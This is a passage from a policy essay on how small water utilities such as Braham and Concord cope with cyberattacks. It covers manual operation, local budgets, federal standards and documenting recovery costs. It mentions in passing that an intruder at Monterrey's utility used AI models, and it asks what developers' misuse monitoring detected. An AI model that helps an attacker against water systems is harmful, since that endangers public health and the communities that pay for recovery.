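One objection to calling local capability a form of influence is that it changes only the community. A developer has no reason to delay a model or train it differently just because two people in Braham can restart a pump. Monterrey's utility kept the intruder out of its water controls, but that did nothing to prevent Claude or GPT from helping another intruder.

This is largely right. Running a plant by hand limits the damage from someone else's decision but gives the town no say in that decision. It does let the town refuse some technologies that suppliers offer, because the plant works without them. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had deliberately kept remote control out of his system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time and money.

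Concord would find it much harder to refuse, because its water plant would need more than twice its current staff to run offline. Jackson Keane, the plant's superintendent, thinks utilities may one day have to disconnect completely, but calls it "a huge cost" that voters would have to choose. A town that keeps its manual skills has more bargaining power with the companies that sell it equipment, including any that sell AI to run the plant. But those skills don't give it any influence over which AI model an attacker uses, because the attacker doesn't ask for its permission.

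The community also pays for much of its own protection. Since the attack, Braham has disconnected its plant from the internet, so nobody can change the treatment from outside the building. Mayor Nate George said another employee or new security technology would strain a budget that depends heavily on state aid, which has stayed flat while costs have risen, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Wealthier places can pay for more protection than poorer ones.

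Higher levels of government could share the cost. The American Water Works Association's *AWWA statement on recent cyber attacks on water systems* (2026) calls for nationwide minimum security requirements, shaped by water professionals and security experts, and says utilities need money, training and timely intelligence. Without funding, such requirements would legally oblige a town like Braham to pay the same bill itself. Lee doubts that another attack would be enough to change national policy, because politicians would have to ask people who are already angry about prices to pay more for water and electricity.

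Good local work may reduce the pressure for change. Braham held its annual Pie Day a few days after the attack, and most people in the affected towns probably noticed little or nothing. If staff fix every failure without publicizing it, legislators and developers won't see how much work and money the attacks take. Utilities could record the overtime, repairs and postponed work that follow each attack, and publish the totals without revealing their security weaknesses.

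Such records would help in asking for public money after an attack like July's. They would not justify billing a developer, since nothing connects the July attacks to a developer's model. Monterrey's utility would have a stronger case, because investigators identified the models the attacker used. It could ask Anthropic and OpenAI what their monitoring detected, when they detected it and whether they tried to warn anyone.
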